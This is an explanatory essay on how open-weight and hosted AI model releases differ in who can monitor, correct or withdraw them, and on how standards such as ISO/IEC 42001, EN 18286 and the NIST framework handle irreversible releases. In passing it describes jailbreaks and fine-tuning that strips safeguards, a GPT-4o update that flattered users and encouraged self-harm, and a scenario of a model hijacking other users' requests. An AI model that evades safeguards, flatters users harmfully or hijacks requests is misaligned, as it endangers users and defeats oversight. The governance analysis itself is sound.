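# Continuous improvement management systems and irreversible releases of AI models

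## How AI models are released and who controls them afterwards

Whether a company can take back an AI model depends largely on how the company released it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate this with two releases by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that ran on computers it controlled. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. That August, OpenAI published another model, gpt-oss-120b, for anyone to download. By early 2026, people were downloading it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If gpt-oss-120b had turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could have deleted its own page and published a better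 version, but it could not have changed or removed the copies on other people's machines.

### Weights and fine-tuning

When a developer releases an AI model for download, people download its weights. A large AI model is essentially a very long calculation. It turns an input, such as a typed question, into numbers, combines them with a fixed set of other numbers, called weights, and converts the result into an output, such as the next word of an answer. The model gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion weights. During training, the developer's software runs the model on enormous quantities of examples and keeps adjusting the weights until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. Training is the expensive part. Afterwards, the weights are enough to run the model with ordinary software and hardware, and because they are only numbers, a copy works exactly as well as the original.

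Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of new examples, which adjusts its weights and changes how it behaves. Developers do this before release, for instance to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can do it too. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, gives the example of users who fine-tune a model on a language or culture missing from its original training data. The agency notes that such customisation usually takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. Users can also change a model without new data, by merging it with other models or by storing its weights at lower precision so that they take up less space.

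Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to stop them refusing requests, and to altered image models that have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Users can also weaken safeguards unintentionally. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which small and apparently harmless fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training, and warns that standard evaluations often miss the change.

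An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run, change and copy. "Open-source" is a stricter term that also implies access to the code and to information about the training data. Mozilla's survey *The state of open source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases. None of them came with the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, so outsiders can run and alter these models but cannot rebuild them.

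### Who can watch, change or withdraw a model

A hosted model runs on computers that its provider controls, and users never hold the weights. They send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests automatically. Because the provider runs the model and receives every request, it can check who its customers are, look for misuse, block accounts, filter the model's inputs and outputs, and replace the model for everyone at once. These controls do not make a hosted model safe. Users find "jailbreaks", prompts worded to get around the safeguards, and researchers have removed protections from hosted models through the fine-tuning services that some providers sell, although a provider that learns of such a problem can still act to address it.

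A developer that publishes weights gives up nearly all of these powers. It may ship filters with the model, but anyone who runs the model can leave them out. The developer also cannot see what people ask the model. Hugging Face can take a model down, but users who already have the weights can share them elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central party that could cut off distribution. Licences do not restore the developer's control either. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's licence forbade this.

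Many people who use open-weight models do not run them but pay a hosting company that has downloaded the weights and sells access, much as OpenAI sells access to its own models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of a word), twice the volume that went through OpenAI's API at the end of March. A host can monitor its customers and cut them off. NTIA notes that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal measures such as takedown requests can work. The most capable open-weight models tend to be the biggest, so some control over them remains. That control belongs to whichever companies run copies, though, and a customer who loses access at one host can turn to another or rent machines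 and load the weights directly.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model run by a hosting company | Open-weight model run by its user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can monitor use | The provider | The hosting company, for its own customers | The user |
| Who can change the model | The provider, for everyone at once | The hosting company, for the copy it runs | The user, for that copy |
| Who can end access | The provider | The hosting company, for its own customers | The user |
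| What the original developer can still do | Everything above, where it is the provider | Publish a new version and ask hosts to switch | Publish a new version and hope that users adopt it |

There are intermediate arrangements as well, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai (GLM) and Moonshot AI (Kimi) make most of the leading open-weight models. In Europe, Mistral publishes open-weight models. In the United States, Meta, Google and OpenAI have all released them, and Amazon joined them with Ergo on 1 December 2026.

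*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. A model's lag is the time since a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. The best hosted model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since because no better open-weight model has appeared. The strongest American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that the laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is longer.

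Other measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones give similar results. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, put the average lag at around three months in October 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI's estimate was four months, a difference in ability about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer for hacking and computer defence. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open-weight model on such tasks, GLM-5.3, scores about as well as the best closed models did roughly half a year earlier. GLM-5.3 is still a formidable hacking tool. In another Epoch AI study, it took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

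The gap between open-weight and hosted models varies a lot between tasks. Amazon (2026) published comparisons alongside Ergo. On DeepSWE, a common programming benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9, ahead of the hosted models Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2). The order reversed on a set of software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which the company kept out of training. Opus 5.5 scored 85.3 and GPT-6 Astra 80.8, against 65.4 for Ergo and 58.6 for Kimi. Differences between the tasks may fully explain the reversal, but developers can also tune a model towards a well-known benchmark, which they cannot do with tasks they have never seen. The average lag of three or four months probably slightly understates how far open-weight models are behind.

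By early November 2026, anyone could download and keep a model with a level of general ability that only hosted models had offered at the start of September.

Usage is harder to measure. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, by Mozilla's count, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. In the same month, open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens on a similar service run by the software company Vercel, according to Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Both figures cover only requests sent through these services. The Chinese business journalist 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, warns that OpenRouter's figures omit requests sent directly to a model's maker, private installations, and consumer apps and websites.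 In the week to 22 November, Chinese models took six of the top nine places on OpenRouter by tokens, but American models led on spending, and Claude took the largest share in most kinds of task.

Lambert, who maintains a public dashboard of data on open-model adoption, calls all existing measurements of it "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026). That seems right, because no one can count the copies that run on private machines. Still, the evidence indicates that use is very large and not confined to hobbyists. In a developer survey that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 79% of respondents used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both.

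### What open weights make possible

The case for publishing weights depends on the same features that take control away from the developer. Independent research is the clearest example. A scientist who has the weights can, without the developer's permission, examine and alter a model's internal workings and repeat an experiment on the same model years later. Casper and colleagues, whose paper is mostly about the risks, credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

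Local control matters to organisations with confidential data, such as hospitals and banks, which can run an open-weight model on their own computers and send nothing to the developer. Amazon says it opened Ergo because customers wanted this sort of control and the freedom to customise a model with their own data. Small communities also benefit. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava plants with a model small enough to work on a phone with no signal.

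At the start of September 2026, the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed model on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. The saving is not guaranteed, because someone has to supply and run the machines. In Mozilla's survey, the most common complaint about open models was the cost of infrastructure or computing, cited by 27% of respondents. Open models also reached production (use in a finished product) 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

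A more political argument for open weights concerns power. If the most capable models exist only on the servers of a few companies, those companies decide who may use them, at what price and for what purposes. Open weights reduce that control, though more over the use of models than over their creation, because training a leading model remains very expensive and only a handful of firms do it. Özcan and colleagues caution that studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models are scarce, so claims about the models' value rely on analogies with open-source software and open science.

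Few people in the debate deny that open-weight models have benefits. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which sells access to hosted models, so he has an interest in their success. Yet SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) quotes him calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. People in the debate disagree mostly about which models are safe enough to publish and who should check beforehand.

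Many users value downloaded weights partly because they are permanent. A hospital can build its systems on them without fearing that the developer will change the model or switch it off. But a developer who discovers a serious fault after publication cannot repair or remove the copies already in use, and even a hosted model can become hard to withdraw once enough people depend on it. Many standards for governing AI nevertheless rest on the plan-do-check-act cycle, in which an organization repeatedly sets aims, carries them out, measures the results and changes what fell short. It is an open question how far that cycle still protects people when the developer cannot undo the release.

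## The plan-do-check-act cycle and the standards built on it

The plan-do-check-act cycle grew out of quality control in factories. Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, laid its foundations in the 1920s. In a 1939 book he described controlled manufacture as three steps (specification, production and inspection) and compared them to the hypothesis, experiment and evaluation of a scientific study. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician, revised Shewhart's scheme in the 1940s and lectured on it in Japan in the early 1950s. His Japanese audience shortened it to plan, do, check and act, and the version in common use goes back to S. Mizuno of the Tokyo Institute of Technology in 1959. Deming preferred "study" to "check" because he thought "check" suggested only finding out whether a change had worked. He wanted people to predict the result of a change, compare the prediction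 with what happened and revise their theory.

A simple example shows why the method suits a factory. Suppose a machine makes bolts that should be 10 mm thick, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 0.02 mm. Every hour an inspector measures four bolts and averages the results. These averages vary half as much as single bolts, so their standard deviation is 0.01 mm. Shewhart's rule puts control limits three standard deviations either side of the target, here at 9.97 and 10.03 mm. A machine that is working properly gives an average outside those limits only about three times in a thousand, so an average of 10.04 mm is a good reason to look for a cause. An engineer finds a worn cutting tool, replaces it and decides to change tools more often. The next few hours of measurements show whether that helped.

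This works because the factory makes the same thing repeatedly. One hour's output is a good guide to the next, measurements arrive quickly, and a bad batch costs little, especially if it has not left the building. Whatever the engineer learns applies to every later bolt. Under these conditions it often makes sense to start with a rough plan and improve it, because each round provides information that more planning would not have.

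AI developers also work in cycles, and what they learn from one model helps with the next. But a developer may release only a few major models a year, and each can reach millions of people before anyone has measured much.

### ISO/IEC 42001 clause by clause

Standards bodies later turned the cycle into requirements for whole organisations. A management system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, rather than for its products. The best-known example is ISO 9001, the quality standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the main such standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services that include AI. The European standards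 bodies adopted it unchanged in March 2026.

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which share their numbering and much of their wording with ISO's other management standards. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes the arrangement as a plan-do-check-act cycle. The match is approximate, because the work need not follow the order of the clauses.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | Stage |
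|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out its role, the intended purpose of its AI systems, who has a stake in them and what the management system covers | Plan |
| 5. Leadership | Have top managers set an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide resources | Plan |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, assess and treat risks, assess impacts on people, set objectives | Plan |
| 7. Support | Supply staff, skills, communication and records | Do |
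| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the risk and impact assessments | Do |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor and measure, run internal audits, hold management reviews | Check |
| 10. Improvement | Deal with nonconformities, remove their causes and keep improving the system | Act |

Clause 6 matters most for a decision to release a model. The organisation must set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, assess its risks against them and choose controls, which are measures that contain or change a risk. It must also assess how its AI systems, and foreseeable misuse of them, could affect individuals, groups and societies.

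The standard leaves each organisation to choose its own criteria. It does not list capabilities that would make a model too dangerous to publish, or tests that a model must pass. Two developers could therefore conform equally well even if one publishes weights that the other would have kept private.

"Improvement" is similarly broad. ISO/IEC define continual improvement as a "recurring activity to enhance performance", and performance includes the results of the management system as well as the results of using AI. A company can improve in this sense by keeping better records or auditing itself more often, without changing any model that people already use.

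Annex A of the standard adds 38 controls, grouped under nine objectives. An organisation compares its own controls with this list and writes a "statement of applicability", which gives reasons for each control that it includes or leaves out. Several of the controls follow a model through its release:

- **Impact assessment.** The organisation sets up a process for assessing effects on individuals, groups and society, and keeps the results.
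- **Verification and validation.** It decides how to test the system and by what criteria. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks that the specification suits the intended purpose.
- **Deployment.** It writes a deployment plan and makes sure that the system meets the relevant requirements before deployment.
- **Operation and monitoring.** It plans for monitoring, repairs, updates and support.
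- **Incident communication.** It plans how to tell users about incidents. A related control gives outsiders a way to report harm.

A company that hosts its model can apply all of these fairly directly. A developer that publishes weights can do everything up to deployment just as well, and arguably has more reason to. After deployment, it depends on other people's reports and on users choosing to install its new versions.

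### Correction and corrective action

A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. Management standards distinguish two responses to it. A correction removes the nonconformity from the affected item, while a corrective action removes its cause so that it does not recur.

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on its own servers, and the chatbot gives a parent the adult dose of a painkiller for a small child. That afternoon the company restores the previous version of the model, which answers the question correctly. This is a correction. The company also writes to customers who received similar answers, which deals with the consequences. Over the next week its engineers trace the error to a recent round of fine-tuning. Nobody had noticed it because all the test questions about doses concerned adults. The engineers add questions about children and block any update that fails them. This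 is the corrective action, and it protects future customers from the same mistake.

If the company had published the chatbot's weights, it could have taken the same corrective action, but the correction would have reached only the copies the company ran itself and those whose owners chose to replace them.

Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to react to a nonconformity and, "as applicable", control and correct it and deal with the consequences. The organisation must then find out what caused the nonconformity and whether similar problems exist elsewhere, and consider whether to remove the cause. It must take any corrective action needed, check that the action worked, change the management system if necessary and keep records. The natural reading of "as applicable" is that an organisation need not do what it cannot do, so a developer that cannot correct the copies of a model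 on other people's machines can still conform by completing the rest of the procedure.

Whether something is a nonconformity also depends on what counts as a requirement. ISO/IEC include any need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory". If a developer's policy is that its model must not help people make poisons, a model that does so is a nonconformity. But if the developer never set a limit on how well its model may find security flaws in software, an auditor would struggle to call a very strong ability to find them a nonconformity, even if criminals were using it.

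### What a certificate covers

An organisation that wants a certificate hires an accredited certification body to audit it. According to Dhiman, a certificate typically lasts three years, with annual surveillance audits. The auditors read documents, interview staff and sample records to check whether the organisation does what the standard and its own policies require, but they do not certify that its models are safe.

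*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) examines this gap for AI that controls machines, such as driverless cars. It draws a comparison with the security of industrial equipment, where one standard (ISO/IEC 27001) covers management and a separate series (IEC 62443) covers the design of the equipment. AI has a management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but a certificate under it does not replace a standard for the design of the AI system itself.

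To illustrate the difference, the researchers split clauses 4 to 10 into 159 audit questions and applied them to an invented operator of autonomous vehicles. They then rated how mature each practice was, based partly on whether the operator monitored and improved it, and compared the rating with a target that rose with the harm a failure could cause. Of the audit results, 89.9% conformed to the standard, but only 34.3% of those reached the researchers' category of high assurance, or between 22.4% and 46.2% when they defined the category differently. The example shows that an organisation can meet nearly every requirement through practices too weak for the risks it runs. It does not measure the gap between conformity and assurance at real companies, because the operator was fictional and the researchers wrote the scoring rules.

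A certificate is still evidence that named people are responsible for AI risks, that the organisation has assessed those risks and that it has a procedure for handling faults. Without an outside audit, many developers might lack one or more of these. The certificate is much weaker evidence about what a given model will do.

### What ISO 9001 requires before and after delivery

ISO 9001 is stricter about release than ISO/IEC 42001. Its 2015 edition has a separate clause on release, which requires the organisation to check at planned stages that a product meets its requirements. The organisation may not hand the product over until these checks are complete, unless a relevant authority and, where appropriate, the customer approve an exception. It must also keep evidence that the product met the acceptance criteria and a record of who authorised its release.

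ISO/IEC 42001 has no such clause in its main body. Its clause on operation covers planning, risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. The closest equivalent is the deployment control in Annex A, which an organisation may leave out with justification. A company whose main activity is releasing models would find that hard to justify, but the difference in status is odd given how important the decision to release is.

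ISO 9001 also requires an organisation to respond to faults found after delivery in a way that suits the fault and its effects. The organisation can correct the product, contain it, take it back, suspend supply, inform the customer or get the customer's agreement to accept the product as it is. A developer that finds a fault in published weights can suspend supply from its own page and publish a corrected version, but it cannot contain or take back the copies that others hold. It often cannot inform its customers individually either, because people can usually download open weights without identifying themselves.

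Another ISO 9001 rule covers processes whose results nobody can check afterwards, such as welding and sterilisation. An inspector cannot measure how much load a weld will bear without breaking it, or test a dressing for sterility without opening it. The manufacturer must therefore validate the process beforehand by showing that the equipment, settings and staff reliably produce good results, and must repeat the validation periodically.

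Publishing a model is only partly similar. The developer keeps a copy and can go on testing it for years, and whatever it discovers will be true of every unaltered copy. Strictly speaking, the rule on unverifiable results therefore does not cover open weights. But the developer will have difficulty acting on what it discovers, so the rule's reasoning still applies. In both cases a later inspection cannot protect the people who already have the product, and the assurance has to come before they receive it.

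ISO put a draft of the next edition of ISO 9001 to a vote in August 2025 and planned to publish the final version in September 2026. ISO gave organisations three years to move to the 2015 edition. If it does so again, auditors will still apply the 2015 rules for some time after the new edition appears.

### EN 18286 and the EU AI Act

European law gives more weight to one standard of this type, EN 18286:2026. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, wrote it to give providers of high-risk AI systems a way to meet Article 17 of the EU's AI Act, which requires them to run a documented quality management system. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The quality system has to cover areas including design, testing, data, risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in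 the Spotlight* presents the standard as the first published in support of the Act.

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the EU's Official Journal published the decision citing it. Authorities will therefore presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the parts of Article 17 that it covers. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, cautions that this presumption is not automatic approval and that authorities can still ask questions.

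The standard is ready well before the duties it supports take effect. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the Act has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, which Dhiman says now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover.

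EN 18286 is also aimed at a narrower group of organisations than ISO/IEC 42001. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of the final text, describes it as primarily for organisations that supply high-risk AI systems. A general-purpose language model is not a high-risk system simply because someone could use it in one. If a company builds a recruitment tool on an open-weight model, that company has to run the quality system for the tool, and the model's developer usually does not. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

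The public consultation draft of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) shows in detail how the approach works, although the final text may differ. Its rules before release are firmer than those of ISO/IEC 42001. The provider must approve the system's requirements, write test plans with numerical limits or other verifiable criteria, and complete validation before placing the system on the market. It must also validate later modifications, including minor ones.

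After release, the provider must monitor the system until nobody uses it. If the provider cannot do this directly, and the risk calls for it, the instructions for use must set out what deployers (organisations that use the system) should monitor. This is one of the few provisions in these standards that would suit an open-weight model reasonably well, because only the people who run such a model can monitor it, though it relies on them to follow the instructions. The provider must report a serious incident within two days if it involves critical infrastructure, ten days if someone has died and fifteen days otherwise.

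The draft takes its procedure for nonconformities from clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 and adds a duty to determine how serious and widespread the problem is. A provider that finds a fault in one system must, for example, find out whether its other systems have it too. It must also tell the relevant authorities, distributors and deployers what it has done about the fault, which can include withdrawing, disabling or recalling the system. Because the provider needs to know where its systems are to do this, the draft requires it to be able to trace each version to the businesses it supplied, but a public download page does not record who those businesses are.

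The rules on changes depend on a similar degree of control. The provider must review both planned and unintended changes and decide whether any of them is a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that alters the system's intended purpose or affects its compliance with the law. For systems that continue to learn, the provider can define and test a range of changes in advance. The provider can do all this when it makes the changes itself, but once other people can fine-tune the weights, it will not hear of most changes. Under the draft's definitions, someone else can become the provider in certain circumstances.

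The draft addresses the irreversibility of harm by requiring a provider to consider whether the harm could be remedied when judging how severe a risk to fundamental rights is. It has no corresponding rule about whether the provider could take the system back. This seems a significant omission even for high-risk systems, since some of them will run on customers' own machines.

Continual improvement has a smaller role here than in ISO/IEC 42001. The draft has a general requirement that providers keep improving the quality system, but its specific clause on improvement is only a recommendation, and the annex that maps the draft to the AI Act omits that clause. The scope of the final standard covers defining, implementing and maintaining a quality system, but no longer mentions improving it. EU product law mainly concerns whether a product complies when it goes on sale. CMS notes that the draft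 focuses on the conformity of each AI system, while ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001 focus on the organisation. The European emphasis is probably more useful for a release that no one can reverse.

### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Organisations cannot be certified against it. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern (set responsibilities and policies), map (understand the system and its context), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (act on them). Organisations are supposed to repeat these throughout a system's life. A July 2024 supplement on generative AI describes twelve areas of risk and suggests more than 200 actions.

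NIST is unusually direct about the choice to release. In its framework, it asks organisations to decide explicitly whether to proceed with development or deployment, and advises them to stop if a system presents unacceptable risks, until they can manage those risks adequately. It also recommends being able to switch off a system that behaves contrary to its intended use. A developer can follow the advice on release for any model, but it cannot switch off copies that other people run. Because the framework is voluntary, a developer that ignores these recommendations loses no certificate and, unless a law or contract refers to the framework, breaks no rule.

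### IBM's certified management system for Granite

IBM, for example, publishes the weights of its Granite language models and holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for how it manages the models. Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001 certification*, report that the certification body Schellman carried out the audit and found no nonconformities, and that the process took less than three months. By then, users had downloaded Granite models more than 30 million times.

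Both authors work for IBM, one of them in product marketing, and they make a strong claim for the certificate. They write that it gives organisations a trusted foundation for using Granite in high-stakes settings such as healthcare and finance. But the absence of nonconformities means only that the auditors found no failure to meet the standard in the evidence they examined, and the models could still have faults. IBM describes other measures that apply more directly to the models, including tests against realistic attacks and a separate set of models, Granite Guardian, that detects risky prompts and responses, although users can run Granite without it.

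Suppose a researcher discovers that one version of Granite, which people have downloaded two million times, writes insecure login code whenever a prompt mentions a certain software library. At the next surveillance audit, Schellman could ask to see how IBM handled the report. If the behaviour breached one of IBM's requirements, IBM should have recorded it, investigated the cause and determined whether other Granite models have the same fault. If IBM found that its security tests had never covered that library, Schellman could expect IBM to have extended the tests and to show that they now catch the fault. Schellman could also ask for an updated risk assessment and evidence that IBM had followed its plan for informing users.

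To help people who already have the model, IBM could put a warning on the download page, publish a repaired version, remove the faulty one and write to any customers whose details it has. Companies that have built Granite into their own products or sell access to it could then switch all their users to the repaired version. Most of the correction might happen this way, particularly if a few large companies account for most of the use, but each company would still have to notice the warning and act on it.

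Schellman could not require IBM to repair or retrieve the other copies, because IBM has no means of doing so. IBM digitally signs its models, which lets users confirm that a copy is genuine but gives IBM no access to it. IBM also could not withdraw permission to use the faulty version, because it releases Granite under Apache 2.0, which grants a perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence to anyone who complies with its terms. If IBM neglected its own procedures, Schellman could suspend or withdraw the certificate. That would embarrass IBM and might matter to its customers, but the two million copies would still produce the same insecure code.

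An auditor has more influence over the next release. ISO/IEC 42001 requires IBM to consider the circumstances that affect its management system, which clearly include its inability to recall what it publishes. Schellman could therefore ask where IBM's risk criteria and deployment plan account for this, and could reasonably treat a complete failure to consider it as a nonconformity. But the standard lets IBM set the criteria. If IBM had considered the matter, documented its reasoning and decided to publish, an auditor who thought the decision reckless would have little basis in the standard for objecting.

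## What can and cannot be undone after a release

As the Granite example shows, a developer may be able to undo one part of a release and not another. Whether a release is irreversible therefore depends on which part of it someone wants to undo. Four things might need undoing:

1. the provider's supply of the model, through a download page or a service that answers requests
2. the copies of the weights that other people hold
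3. the knowledge and methods that people gained by using or studying the model
4. the harm that the model has already helped to cause

Undoing the supply means ending it, and undoing any of the others means returning to the situation that would have existed without the release, or close enough that the difference no longer matters. A release is irreversible in one of these respects if nobody can do that, however much money or effort they put in. If somebody could do it, but only with a lot of money, time or disruption, the release is hard to reverse. People often call both "irreversible", which is confusing because preparation can make a hard reversal easier but cannot bring back files from a stranger's computer.

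| What someone might undo | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Possible, often within hours. Users who lose the service bear much of the cost, which grows with their dependence on it | Possible and cheap for the developer's own page. Hosting companies and other websites may go on supplying the model |
| Copies | Normally none exist outside the provider and its cloud partners, unless the weights leak | Impossible. The developer cannot even find them all |
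| Knowledge and methods | Impossible, but the provider can make some methods useless by changing the model | Impossible, and methods that work on the published weights go on working |
| Harm | Depends on the harm. The provider's records can help to find the people affected | Depends on the harm. The developer usually has no records of use |

With both kinds of model, a provider cannot take back dangerous knowledge once a user has spread it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a user who gets a model to help design a dangerous pathogen. If the provider notices at once, closing the account may be enough. If the user has already circulated the design, the provider can stop other people from obtaining similar designs but can do nothing about the first one. The paper therefore recommends filters that automatically block such an answer before it reaches the user.

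Hosted models and models with published weights differ more when the knowledge is about how to misuse the model itself. If someone publishes a jailbreak for a hosted model, the provider can't withdraw the jailbreak but can change the model or its filters so that the prompt stops working. But instructions for fine-tuning the safeguards out of published weights remain useful for as long as anyone has those weights.

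Whether harm can be undone depends more on what happened than on how the developer released the model. A provider can refund a customer, and a programmer can repair insecure code that a model wrote, but nobody can reverse a death. Keeping records can help a provider respond to harm. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company keeps customers' data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to study and respond to jailbreaks, a policy it admits has real downsides with customers. Similar records could let a provider warn everyone who had received a particular piece of faulty code.

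### Restricting a hosted model

O'Brien and his co-authors use the term "deployment corrections" for five types of restriction that a provider can place on a model after release. They borrow much of their approach from cybersecurity, where companies have long planned for break-ins that their defences fail to prevent. They limit the approach to hosted models because they consider the restrictions largely unenforceable for open ones.

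The provider can restrict who uses the model by blocking particular accounts, groups or internet addresses, or by serving only an approved list of users. An approved list is useful in an emergency because the provider can cut off the general public while hospitals and power companies keep their access. But the provider has to know who its users are, which is hard when they reach the model through another company's app.

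The developer can limit how much people use the model, for instance by capping the number of prompts per hour or the number of applications that other firms may build on it. This slows misuse that requires many outputs, such as a disinformation campaign, but would do little to stop someone who needs a single dangerous answer.

After a release, the provider can restrict a model's features, for example by filtering outputs, reducing the amount of text the model can consider at once, stopping customers from fine-tuning it or preventing it from setting its own sub-goals. The provider can also try to train a dangerous ability out of the model, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a common training method steers a model away from dangerous answers but leaves the ability in place.

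A developer can restrict uses of a released model by banning high-stakes applications in its terms, offering narrower versions of the model, or cutting off tools such as web browsing. A ban on high-stakes applications depends on the developer knowing its customers.

Finally, the provider can shut the model down. That may mean withdrawing earlier versions too, if they could share the fault. In extreme cases, the provider might cut the power to the machines, delete the model, or promise not to bring it back without an independent review.

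One of their invented scenarios shows why a provider might want the milder options. A company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and users discover that they can now run automated agents without interruption. Many start-ups build products this way. Then journalists find that people are using such agents to destabilise a small country's government, and other agents turn out to be stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except a few safety-critical customers. This does not undo the theft, but it leaves ordinary users with a slower version of the service while the company identifies the culprits. Some months later, the company raises the limit again.

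A provider can respond quickly to a problem with a released model only if it has prepared. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that it decide in advance which threats matter and what evidence should trigger a response. For biological weapons, the trigger might be proof that someone is using the model to design a new pathogen. The provider would then call an emergency meeting, keep the model running only for safety-critical customers and move everyone else to an older model until it had fixed the problem.

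A response plan also has to specify who may shut a model down. In another scenario, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at one in the morning. By five the security team understands roughly what is happening. The chief executive is asleep, but the team leader shuts the model down because the response plan allows it. At Toyota, any production line worker could pull a cord to stop the line, and the researchers suggest that AI companies might share authority in a similar way. Some failures happen too fast for anyone to step in. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour, so a provider may need some restrictions to start automatically. But if the triggers are too sensitive, staff will learn to ignore them, or the provider will withdraw a model unnecessarily.

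Customers that rely on a model for something critical should also have a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. Contracts should allow the provider to interrupt the service, and should not include uptime guarantees that would push it to restore a dangerous model early. Any partner that holds a copy of the weights must agree to follow the provider's decisions.

After an incident, the provider repairs the model, tests the repair, finds out why its earlier checks missed the fault and changes them. This process closely resembles the plan-do-check-act cycle, and it can work here because the provider still controls the model at the last step. The 2023 framework was only a proposal and its detailed scenarios were hypothetical, but a large real withdrawal came three years later.

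### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic.

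Herrera and Nolan (2026) describe what followed in *The week that changed AI*. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive mentioned the finding on an unrelated call with White House officials, who encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary. The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or remove the models. The Commerce Department then imposed export controls. Its letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, and both models were offline by 10 pm.

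The order formally concerned only foreign nationals, but it covered those living in the United States. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that these included Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's other models stayed available. If the company had known its customers better, it might have been able to use the first type of correction and block only some of them, instead of having to use the last type.

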